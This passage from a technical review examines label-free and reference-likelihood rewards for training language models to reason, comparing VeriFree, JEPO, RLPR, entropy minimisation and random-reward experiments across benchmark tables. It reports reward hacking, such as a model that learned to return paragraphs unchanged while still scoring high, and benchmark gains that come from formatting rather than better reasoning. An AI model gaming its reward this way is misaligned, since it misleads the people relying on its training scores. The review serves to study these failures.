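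To move from judging responses to writing them, Wen and colleagues labelled 5,000 pairs of responses with a version of the method, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A reward model from Claude 4 Opus scored this assistant about as highly, on average, as an assistant trained with professional human labels, though the score is again a model's preference. The assistant did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where correctness is easiest to define.

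The method's developers acknowledge that it can find only concepts that are already salient to the model, meaning ones it readily uses to sort examples. When they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. They also found that training on 5,000 human labels produced a better Claude 4 Sonnet reward model on average than the method did. People would still have to check whether the model had understood a concept as intended.

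A salient concept can also displace the intended one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods, including one that is similar to Wen and colleagues' but needs less compute. When the task was to judge whether statements by politicians and other public figures were factually correct, nearly every method, including that one, sorted the statements by political leaning instead. On grade-school mathematics, adding a note that someone agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points.

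Canavan and colleagues then mixed mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to be done, which have no agreed answer. A good method would have given high confidence on the mathematics and low confidence on the politics. All of the label-free methods gave similar confidence on both, so their confidence didn't show which questions had a correct answer.

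## Does it help to have a reference answer that cannot be matched?

A reference answer helps most when it is short. Rewarding a model for reasoning that makes a short reference more probable has worked about as well as checking its answers. In the widest comparison so far, the same training did no better than plain fine-tuning on the references when they were hundreds of tokens long. A more selective reward did better on long answers, as judged by a model.

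In the earlier headache example, a claim vote usually didn't reward the blood pressure check because too few responses mentioned it. A physician's written reply that recommends the check would provide the missing information, but no rule can match a response against it. The methods below use the model's own probabilities to compare the two.

### Deriving the reward

The basic procedure has four steps:

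1. The model reads a prompt x and writes its reasoning z, followed by an answer.
2. A program removes that answer and puts the reference answer y* in its place.
3. The model processes the combined text once, which gives a probability for each token of the reference.
4. A formula turns these probabilities into a single reward for the reasoning.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, derive the simplest formula from an ordinary checker. Suppose the checker gives 1 if an answer y matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. For a given piece of reasoning, the average reward over all the answers the model might write next is

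Σ_y π(y | x, z) · 1[y = y*] = π(y* | x, z)

This is the probability of the reference. If the model would write the reference three times in ten after some reasoning, that reasoning gets a reward of 0.3. VeriFree therefore has the same goal as training with an exact-match checker, but with less noise, because the reward doesn't depend on which answer the model samples. The goals are the same only if a single string counts as correct.

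Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, start from a different goal, which is to raise the log-probability of the reference averaged over all possible reasoning. That quantity is hard to optimise directly, but Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound:

log E_z[π(y* | x, z)] ≥ E_z[log π(y* | x, z)]

The right-hand side is the average reward, where the reward is the log-probability of the reference answer. The JEPO method tightens the bound by averaging the probability over several rollouts before taking the logarithm.

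Both methods also train the model to write the reference answer after its reasoning. VeriFree weights this training by the probability of the reference, while JEPO in its basic form always gives it full weight. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the reasoning ends in "a total of 7 apples" but the correct answer is 6. Basic JEPO would still train the model at full weight to write 6 after that reasoning. VeriFree would give this training little weight, because 6 is improbable at that point.

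### Confidence in somebody else's answer

A confidence reward scores the tokens the model chose, whereas these rewards score tokens that somebody else chose. Suppose the reference is 15, and three rollouts leave the model with these probabilities for its final answer:

| Rollout | Probability of 12 | Probability of 15 | Reward for confidence in its own answer | Reward for the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
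| A | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Confidence ranks A first and B last, and the reference reverses that order. The reference also ranks C above A, although both would usually answer 12 and earn no reward from a checker. The scores still come from the model's probabilities, but the reference determines what counts as right.

A drawback of the substitution in step 2 is that the reward doesn't depend on the answer the model wrote. This matters little when the answer is a number that follows directly from the reasoning. But a letter of advice could leave out the blood pressure check even if the reasoning mentions it.

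### Why the probability of a long reference vanishes

The probability of a reference answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks exponentially with length. Suppose the model gives each token of the reference a probability of 0.50 after reasoning A, and 0.55 after better reasoning B.

| Length of reference | Probability after A | Probability after B | Log-probability after A | Log-probability after B |
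|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| 6 tokens | 0.016 | 0.028 | −4.2 | −3.6 |
| 200 tokens | 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁵² | −138.6 | −119.6 |

At 200 tokens, both probabilities are too small for the usual 32-bit number format, which rounds them to zero, but the log-probabilities differ by 19, easily enough to rank B above A.

VeriFree subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so tiny rewards produce tiny updates. Dividing by it, as GRPO does, would restore the scale if the computer stored the numbers exactly. But B is about 190 million times as probable as A, so the rollout with the highest reward in a group would get nearly all the credit.

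Logarithms create a different problem. If a token's probability falls from 0.0001 to 0.00001, perhaps because the reference used an unusual synonym, the log-probability drops by 2.3, the same as when an important word falls from 0.9 to 0.09. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by averaging the token probabilities. In the paper's example, the products of (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9) differ by a factor of five, but the averages are 0.54 and 0.55.

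### Results with short references

Zhou and colleagues kept only references of fewer than seven tokens, which left about 61,000 questions. They compared VeriFree with training on the verdicts of a separate model that judged whether each answer matched the reference. These are percentages correct on MMLU-Pro:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 47.2 | 59.8 |
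| Verdicts of a separate model | 47.0 | 63.0 | 65.9 |
| VeriFree | 46.9 | 63.5 | 67.2 |

Some of the improvement probably comes from base models learning to answer in the expected form, but this applies to both kinds of training. VeriFree matched the separate judge without having to run one.

Yu and colleagues removed the length limit and trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions outside mathematics. The model's mean score on seven benchmarks rose from 40.9% to 53.6%, compared with 52.6% for training with a rule-based checker and 49.4% for VeriFree. Their reward averaged the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens. When they used the likelihood of the whole reference instead, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%.

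They also subtract the score that the reference gets without any reasoning, and set negative results to zero. The subtracted amount is the same for every rollout to a prompt, so GRPO would cancel it. The step must therefore help mainly through the cut-off at zero, which stops GRPO from ranking rollouts against each other when their reasoning was worse than none. Leaving out the step lowered the TheoremQA score by 2.7 points.

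The most useful evidence about confidence is a small test of the reward itself. Human annotators marked eight responses to each of 100 questions, half of them mathematical, and Yu and colleagues measured how well several rewards ranked responses to the same question. On the general questions, a rule-based checker had an AUROC of 0.61 and a model trained to verify answers had 0.69. The average probability a model assigned to the reference answer beat both, even when the model had only half a billion parameters. On mathematics it also beat the trained verifier's 0.92. By comparison, a model's confidence in its own response was higher for the right response in only 59% of Taubenfeld and colleagues' pairs. The models and questions differ, but a gap this large suggests that the reference accounts for most of the reward's accuracy.

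### Did reasoning training beat plain fine-tuning?

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested the main formulas on both short and long references. They trained two 3-billion-parameter instruct models, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5. As a baseline, they used supervised fine-tuning to train the models to write the reference right after the question, with no reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH at temperature 0 (greedy) and temperature 1 (sampled).

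| Training | Llama, greedy | Llama, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Qwen, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 10.8 | 21.2 | 16.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4 | 10.0 | 18.3 | 12.0 |
| Exact-match checker | 42.7 | 41.4 | 55.9 | 55.4 |
| Probability of reference | 44.2 | 41.4 | 56.5 | 53.3 |
| Average probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 57.4 | 47.3 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 56.8 | 44.2 |

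With short answers, every form of reasoning training reached about three times the accuracy of supervised fine-tuning on the same references. The choice of formula made little difference for greedy answers.

The choice of reward did matter for sampled answers, because the log-probability reward heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If the reference's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the log-probability reward drops by 4.6 and the probability reward by only 0.0099. A model trained on log-probability therefore keeps some probability on every plausible answer, which is nearly the opposite of sharpening. It loses accuracy when a sampler picks one of the less likely answers, but it rarely puts nearly all its probability on a wrong answer.

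Kwiatkowski and colleagues used two datasets with long references: mathematical proofs and Alpaca, a set of general instructions with mostly long answers. They had no checker for these answers, so they measured the average log-probability per token of references held out from training. Values closer to zero are better.

| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
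| None | −1.287 | −1.184 | −1.349 | −1.397 |
| Probability of reference | −1.286 | −1.186 | −1.577 | −1.298 |
| Average probability | −1.116 | −1.022 | −0.951 | −0.899 |
| Log-probability | −1.112 | −1.017 | −0.940 | −0.890 |
| JEPO | −1.110 | −1.022 | −0.944 | −0.898 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.113 | −1.017 | −0.938 | −0.891 |
| Tokens of reasoning before training | 474 | 226 | 134 | 84 |
| Tokens of reasoning after log-probability training | 9 | 5 | 14 | 17 |

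Reasoning training never beat supervised fine-tuning by more than about 0.002 per token. The probability reward taught the models almost nothing about proofs, as expected when the product of the token probabilities is close to zero. The log-probability reward matched fine-tuning because the models stopped reasoning. Five of the remaining tokens are formatting, so by the end the Qwen model was writing its proofs straight after the question, as the fine-tuned baseline did.

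At the start of training, shorter reasoning tended to make the reference more probable, which explains the initial fall in length. The reasoning later lengthened again on mathematics problems with short answers, but not on proofs. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short reasoning preserved the reasoning but made the references less probable. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tried first training a model to write answers after reasoning. That model kept 100 to 200 tokens of reasoning but only matched fine-tuning.

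They suggest that a long answer lets the model work things out internally as it goes. The way the reward is computed may also contribute. When the model predicts the 150th token of a reference proof, it is given the previous 149, which already contain much of the argument, so its own reasoning can do little to improve the prediction.

Tang and colleagues got a better result on proofs. JEPO beat supervised fine-tuning with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, again measured by the probability of held-out references. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that those runs were about ten times as long as their own. When Tang and colleagues removed the part of the training that directly teaches the model to write the reference, progress levelled off at a worse score, so a large part of the benefit came from imitating the reference.

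Neither group graded any proofs that the models wrote. A valid proof that took a different route from the reference would make the reference less probable, and a model can learn the style of the references without learning to prove anything. These scores measure how well a model predicts the references, and supervised fine-tuning optimises that directly.

### Counting the tokens that depend on the reasoning

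The reasoning that comes before a long reference barely changes the probability of most of its tokens. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues estimate in *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025, revised 2026) that only 2% to 3% of tokens typically depend on the reasoning, and the rest add noise. If one informative token differs by δ between rollouts and the others fluctuate independently by σ₀, then averaging over t tokens gives a signal of δ/t and noise of about σ₀/√t, so their ratio is δ/(σ₀√t). With δ = 0.4 and σ₀ = 0.05, the signal is 3.3 times the noise for a 6-token reference, but only half the noise for a 258-token one.

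One remedy is to give more weight to difficult tokens. In *Native Reasoning Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that a plain average across tokens can reward empty reasoning because easy tokens dominate the average, so they weight each token by how improbable it was without reasoning. They trained Llama and Mistral base models on 200,000 general question-answer pairs and report better results on reasoning benchmarks than with supervised fine-tuning, VeriFree, JEPO or RLPR.

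Xu and colleagues instead weight the tokens whose probability varies most across rollouts. The reward for rollout i is

rᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ · clip(cᵢⱼ), with wⱼ = exp(ω·σⱼ) / Σₖ exp(ω·σₖ)

Here cᵢⱼ is the probability of reference token j after rollout i's reasoning, and σⱼ is its standard deviation across the group. Clipping limits each probability to between about 0.05 and 0.85, which removes most of the variation in very easy tokens and odd word choices. The setting ω was between 1 and 2. (If σⱼ is the standard deviation of a probability, as the definition implies, it can't exceed 0.5, so no token counts more than 2.7 times as much as another. One caption mentions log-probabilities instead, which would allow much larger weights.)

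The method also filters prompts before training, keeping mainly those whose most variable tokens vary strongly across rollouts. During training, a rubric gate checks the answers that the reward ignores. A reference copy of the model uses the reference answer to write up to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. The algorithm skips a group of 16 rollouts unless at least one rollout meets each criterion and every rollout in the top quarter by reward meets at least 60% of the criteria.

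Xu and colleagues tested four tasks. In ParaRev, the model revises a paragraph of a scientific paper after reviewers' comments, and the references average 258 tokens. RaR-Medicine has medical questions with references averaging 116 tokens. For both, OpenAI's o4-mini compared each answer with the untrained model's, so a score of 50 means no improvement. The other two tasks, labelling contract clauses and doing financial calculations, have checkable answers. The first is scored by macro-F1 (an average accuracy score across labels) and the second by per cent correct.

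| Training | ParaRev | RaR-Medicine | Contracts | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.1 | 58.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43.1 | 49.7 | – | – |
| Average log-probability | 49.5 | 48.0 | 73.6 | 66.4 |
| Average probability | 54.3 | 52.3 | 78.2 | 66.8 |
| Variance-weighted probability | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| With rubric gate | 61.6 | 56.1 | 80.8 | – |
| With gate and filter | 63.7 | 57.6 | 84.5 | 68.4 |

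Xu and colleagues label the log-probability row VeriFree, but VeriFree uses the plain probability, so the row doesn't test that method. The row's result does match Kwiatkowski and colleagues' finding that average log-probability is no better than the alternatives at getting useful reasoning out of long references.

On ParaRev, the full method beat supervised fine-tuning by 20 points. This is consistent with the earlier parity, because a judge's preference and the probability of a reference are different measures. The model was also larger, with 14 billion parameters, and the reward trained only its reasoning, so it couldn't improve its score just by learning to recite references. The judge had the reference revision and checked for the same changes, which favours any model trained towards the references. But supervised fine-tuning also used the references, and the resulting model lost to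 the untrained one. On HealthBench, which comes from a different source, the medical training added only 0.6 points for the 14B model and 2.1 for a 4B model.

The gate was necessary on ParaRev. Without it, the model sometimes learned to return the paragraph unchanged and still earned a high reward. A revised paragraph repeats much of the original, so the reference is fairly predictable even after useless reasoning. Adding the rubric scores to the reward instead of using them as a gate didn't prevent this, and the win rate was only 54.6%.

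### How much of the benefit comes from the reference?

None of these studies replaced the reference with the model's own answer while keeping everything else the same, so we can only estimate how much of the improvement came from the reference. For short answers, the closest comparison is in the EMPO experiments, which trained on the same questions with and without correct answers. Measured against the untrained models given worked examples, training by voting on meaning produced 43% of the gain from training with correct answers for the 7B model and 90% for the 14B model. The reference therefore accounted for about a tenth to more than half of the improvement in these two models. The 3B model gained nothing from either method.

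Yu and colleagues' results fall in the same range. On their four general benchmarks, Zuo and colleagues' majority-vote method raised the average from 44.9% to 50.5%, half the gain from RLPR. The majority-vote model had trained on 500 mathematics problems, though, so some of the difference may come from the training questions.

To test how the quality of the reference matters for long answers, Xu and colleagues replaced the human-written references with the best of four answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and trained again. The trained model's win rate against the untrained model fell from 63.7% to 57.4% on ParaRev and from 57.6% to 55.1% on RaR-Medicine, so it kept between half and two thirds of its gain. These win rates were within two points of those of Claude's references, which beat the untrained model in 58.9% and 56.5% of comparisons. If that pattern held for references written by the model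 itself, there would be almost nothing to gain, because those references would win only about half of such comparisons.

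## How much of the reported improvement is better reasoning?

On mathematics benchmarks, much of the improvement from confidence training comes from models learning to finish their responses and put the answer where the checker can extract it. Even random rewards raised the accuracy of some Qwen models by more than 20 points. A model pretrained without the test questions also improved, which suggests that leaked answers don't explain all of the gains, but its improvement could have come from better formatting.

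### Right answers in the wrong place

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues trained five Qwen models on the 7,500 training problems in MATH. They used three rewards: self-certainty, token entropy and length-normalised log-probability. Each step covered 128 problems, with eight rollouts each. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH-500 for the first two rewards.

| Model | Before | Self-certainty, step 20 | Self-certainty, step 80 | Token entropy, step 20 | Token entropy, step 80 |
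|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 45.4 | 54.0 | broke down |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 53.2 | 72.0 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 72.2 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2 | 63.0 | 67.0 | 66.8 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 49.6 | 61.9 | broke down |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy generally rises for about 20 steps and then declines. Qwen2.5-3B followed that pattern, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept its gains, Qwen3-4B was still improving on token entropy after step 20, and the instruct model only got worse.

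To see where the early gain came from, they sorted Qwen2.5-3B's responses to 496 problems by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the box the prompt asked for.

| | Before | Step 20 | Step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Right answer, wrong format | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 205 | 206 | 235 |

The benchmark score counts only the first row, which rose by 28 problems in 20 steps. Over the same period, the number of right answers in any format slipped from 291 to 289, so formatting accounts for the entire gain. By step 40 the model gave 30 fewer right answers than at the start. (The paper prints 235 right answers for step 40, a larger decline, but its own counts show that two totals are swapped.)

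Length was a problem for the Qwen3 models on MATH-500, where each response was limited to 3,072 tokens. In one example, Qwen3-1.7B reached the correct answer, 9/256, after about 2,900 tokens, but kept checking it and hit the limit before boxing it. After 40 steps of token-entropy training, the model solved the same problem in a few lines. After 80 steps, its response to a polynomial division problem was just as brief, but it added the terms incorrectly and boxed the wrong result.

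Results on a test with a higher token limit don't suggest that the shorter responses contained better reasoning. Training on token entropy raised Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 score by 20 points, but its score on AIME 2025, where the limit was 20,480 tokens, fell from 50.0% to 30.8%. That drop could be chance, since it is only five problems out of 26.

Zhang and colleagues also counted 14 words that often mark a turn or a condition in an argument, such as "but", "wait", "unless" and "perhaps". During self-certainty training, their frequency in Qwen3-1.7B's responses fell from 0.054 to 0.034. The proposed explanation is that losing some of these words at first stops a model from checking endlessly, but losing more makes it stick with its first idea. That is plausible for Qwen3-1.7B, but it fits Qwen3-4B less well, because that model's accuracy fell by five points between steps 20 and 80 while the frequency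 was 0.044 at both steps.

### Blending a base model with an instruct model

Why did the instruct model gain nothing? Zhang and colleagues think the reason is its low entropy, which leaves little uncertainty for training to remove. They tested this by blending the weights of a base model and an instruct model:

θ = r · θ_instruct + (1 − r) · θ_base

Here θ stands for a model's weights and r for the instruct model's share. They then trained each blend on self-certainty.

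| Instruct share, r | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy before training | 0.812 | 0.828 | 0.709 | 0.489 | 0.436 | 0.377 |
| Gain from training | clear | clear | clear | clear | little or none | little or none |

The gains stop as entropy falls. But blending in instruct weights also makes the model better at following instructions, and a blend with 20% instruct weights may already box its answers reliably. The experiment therefore can't show whether the gains stop because entropy is low or because little formatting is left to fix. Giving every blend a few worked examples in the prompt would help separate the two explanations, because it would remove most of the formatting trouble before training began.

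Zhang and colleagues call the Qwen3 models base models, but a score of 50% on AIME 2025 and long, self-checking responses suggest that the models had already been trained to reason. If so, further training can still raise the score of a model already trained to reason when its responses exceed the length limit.

### How good were the models before training?

If a model's starting score is measured too low, the improvement from training looks larger than it is. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, three of them on confidence rewards, with official figures and standardised evaluations of the same models. Most of the papers reported much lower starting scores. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did in a proper evaluation.

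Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500 before training under standardised evaluation, while papers on label-free training tend to start from about 50%. If a paper reports a rise from 50% to 70%, the gain over the standardised score would be about 6 points instead of 20. Likely causes of the low starting scores include unsuitable prompts, poor answer extraction, the wrong temperature and tight length limits, all of which can be fixed without training.

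Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and didn't rerun the trained models, whose scores might also rise under a better evaluation. Their comparison therefore casts doubt on the size of the claimed gains but doesn't show that they are zero. Settling the question would require testing a model before and after training in the same well-chosen set-up.

### Rewards from a coin toss

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a series of increasingly useless rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

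| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The majority answer among 64 responses from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers that matched the majority vote beat rewarding answers at random by less than 6 points. Useless rewards, such as the random one, did little or nothing for OLMo and Llama models and sometimes made them worse.

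Random rewards should cancel out, since every response is as likely to gain as to lose. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement they saw to GRPO's clipping. Once a token's probability has risen past an upper limit, clipping ignores further positive advantages but still applies negative ones, which push the probability back down. With a band of 20%, a token that starts at 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024, while one that starts at 0.90 can never reach its limit of 1.08. Random updates therefore favour tokens that were already likely. When the team removed clipping, accuracy under random rewards rose in some runs and fell in others. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a toy problem with two equally good options, where GRPO drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start.

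One of those existing habits, writing Python code without being able to run it, is useful in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model wrote code in 65% of its responses and was right in 60.9% of those, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code above 90%. Forcing every response to start with "Let's solve this using Python." raised accuracy to 64.4% without training, and *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a gain of 19.4 points from a prompt unrelated to the task.

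Researchers still disagree about what causes the improvement. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, lists leaked test questions as a rival explanation. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that useless rewards prompt Qwen to retrieve memorised answers. Results on AIME 2025, which is newer than the models' training data, fit this explanation. On that test, Shao and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage over the other rewards, which changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

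Leakage can't explain all of the improvement either, since the review also cites gains in models outside the Qwen family. The 2026 paper *Probe with Participation Trophies* describes coin-toss training of an OLMo-2 checkpoint on strings of random tokens instead of problems. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, so the prompt matters even when neither the question nor the reward contains any information.

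Using confidence rewards, Agarwal and colleagues got large mathematics gains on the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B and almost none on Llama, which is the pattern that random rewards produce. Confidence may still have helped the Qwen model, but only a comparison with random rewards could show how much. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Shao and colleagues recommend such controls as a routine diagnostic.

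### Raising entropy instead of lowering it

If low entropy marks correct reasoning, training a model to be less certain should hurt it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, found the opposite. They removed the reward altogether and trained only on a small bonus for higher entropy, using a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. These are accuracies on MATH-500:

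| Model | Before | After raising entropy | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 63.4 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 | 57.2 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.8 | 47.8 | 10 |

Tianle Wang, from a laboratory at City University of Hong Kong, repeated the first experiment with the same code and got a rise from 39.8% to 63.8%.

Formatting could explain nearly all of it. When the team instead trained the smallest model on a single geometry problem and rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose by 37.6 points. According to the conference abstract, only 8.6 of those points came from anything beyond format correction. That leaves 29 points for formatting, more than the 27.4 that the entropy bonus produced. In one printed example, the untrained model copied the question and then repeated "Highlight" without ever giving an answer. Either a little extra randomness or a stronger preference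 for ordinary solutions might break such a loop.

Raising and lowering entropy both help a model that starts out failing to answer, so higher scores after lowering it don't by themselves show that confident reasoning is more often correct.

### One problem and ten steps

The boldest defence of confidence training came from the same sail problem. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, trained models to lower their entropy on that one problem for ten steps. They report these average scores over six benchmarks of mathematics, logic and code:

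| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.2 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.3 | 49.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, already trained with verifiable rewards | 49.3 | 44.5 |

The score in the first row matches that of the best of the models that learned from correct answers in Gao and colleagues' comparison. A model seems unlikely to learn much mathematics from ten training steps on one problem, and they don't think it does. They describe the method as reshaping the model's probabilities without adding knowledge.

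The scores somewhat overstate the method's benefit. The team reports peak results, and average mathematics scores differed by as much as a factor of two between repeated runs with identical settings. They chose the sail problem because the model solved it only some of the time, which they could know only by checking answers. The results across models follow a familiar pattern, with a large gain for the mathematics model, little gain for Llama, and losses for the models that had already learned to answer.

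A later version of the work, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, addresses the concern that test questions had leaked into the training data. It describes a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on strictly decontaminated data. One-shot training still brought substantial gains in mathematics, logic and coding. This is the strongest evidence that leaked questions don't explain the improvement, because a model can't retrieve answers it has never seen.

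It doesn't answer the formatting objection. A freshly pretrained model hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so it has more to gain than most models from learning to finish and box an answer. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) also accept that useless rewards can help models without leaked data, but they conclude that lowering entropy alone isn't enough to improve a model.

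Formatting gains are real gains, because someone who asks a model for an answer is better off if the model gives one. But a better prompt or a higher length limit may achieve the same gains with less compute, and neither risks the later decline in accuracy.

### When there is no box to fill

Such artefacts are easier to find in mathematics, where a researcher can look for the right number outside the answer box, as Zhang and colleagues did. This separates finding the answer from presenting it. Nobody can do the same for a letter of advice, because it has no answer box and no right number to look for.

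Some of the reported gains may disappear on tasks where answers cannot be extracted or checked. For example, if a model scores higher because it has learned to put its answer in a box, that won't help it write to a patient.

Other gains may be mistaken for better quality. Suppose one in five of a model's letters is cut off at the length limit, and a model judge gives complete letters 8 out of 10 and truncated ones 3. The average is 7. If training teaches the model only to stop in time, the average rises to 8, although the advice in a complete letter is no better than before. It is reasonable for complete letters to score higher, but a researcher would be wrong to interpret the extra point as sounder advice. Scoring only the complete letters before and after training would expose the error, as would training another copy of the model on random rewards.

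Losing words such as "perhaps" and "unless" could also matter more in medical advice than in mathematics solutions, where they are mostly signs of hesitation. In medical advice they may carry the content, as in "rest at home unless the headache gets worse". A confidence reward that discourages such words could remove a warning while making the advice read better, though none of these studies measured this.

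### What the model's confidence means afterwards

Training on confidence also makes confidence less informative. In the earlier set of 100 prompts, the model's leading answer was right on 55, each with a probability of 0.63, and wrong on 45, each with a probability of 0.40. Before training, a user could use these probabilities to separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly. In the limit of consensus training, every leading answer has a probability of 1, so the user can no longer identify the 45 wrong answers this way.

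*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Qwen3-1.7B's average self-certainty rose from 55.03 at step 30 to 61.54 at step 80 during training with Intuitor, while its validation accuracy fell from 73.43% to zero. Gao and colleagues suggest that lowering entropy might calibrate a model with few resources, but they left testing this to future work.

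Training with verifiable rewards has a milder version of this problem. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the gap between the probabilities Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave to correct and incorrect responses narrowed after GRPO training with correct answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes severe overconfidence after such training. A checker at least avoids rewarding wrong answers, which a confidence reward can't do.

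Sharpening also makes a model's responses less diverse. Researchers measure how useful that diversity is with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is right. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its responses has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If sharpening removes that rare solution, the chance falls to zero, even if single-attempt accuracy improves on other problems. In the code experiments, training on agreement between outputs usually lowered the share of problems solved at least once, though Xu and colleagues' ERPO raised it. The confidence experiments discussed here mostly report single-attempt accuracy.

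Verifiable rewards have a similar effect. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), models rewarded for correct answers eventually solved fewer of the training questions than the untrained model did with the same number of samples. Their answers became less varied even on questions they had never solved, where variety was most needed. Users who ask for a story or advice may also want variety for its own sake.

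No published work appears to have tested whether confidence training makes a model less willing to say "I don't know". The nearest evidence is in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025), which used mathematics problems written without the information needed to solve them. Standard training with verifiable rewards cut the rate at which models declined to answer by more than 80% in some cases. Making such problems 10% of the training data reversed much of that drop, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

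A confidence reward might make a model more likely to refuse or more likely to guess. It doesn't penalise a refusal for failing to match an answer key, and a stock phrase such as "I don't have enough information" is easy to predict, so a model that often declines could learn to decline too much. A model that usually guesses, and does so fluently, would more likely learn to guess every time.

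## Why do the gains fade with longer training, and can that be prevented?

Training on confidence or agreement usually raises accuracy for between twenty and a few hundred steps, then lowers it. Carefully chosen training settings delay the decline, and some newer methods slow it further. But none of the experiments below shows a label-free reward staying useful for thousands of steps on a large set of problems. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics, and most of the remedies need an answer that a program can extract.

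### Five rewards on the same problems

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with a reward based on majority vote and once with a reward based on the correct answers. Each step covered 64 problems with eight rollouts each, so one pass through the data took about 265 steps. On three sets of competition problems, training on majority vote at first matched or beat training on correct answers. Then the accuracy of the model trained on majority vote fell while its reward kept rising.

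They also tried to tune the problem away, using voting and four confidence rewards. These are some of the results for voting:

- **Rollouts.** With 32 rollouts per problem, training collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220. With eight or fewer it lasted the whole pass. More rollouts make each vote more reliable, but they also speed up sharpening.
- **Mini-batch size**, the number of problems that go into each update of the weights. With one problem per update, training collapsed within 20 steps, because most updates used rewards computed from an older version of the model. With all 64 in a single update, it was at its most stable.
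- **KL penalty.** A weight of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

Even with the most stable settings combined, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the training data. He et al. conclude that the collapse is a fundamental limitation, not an engineering problem.

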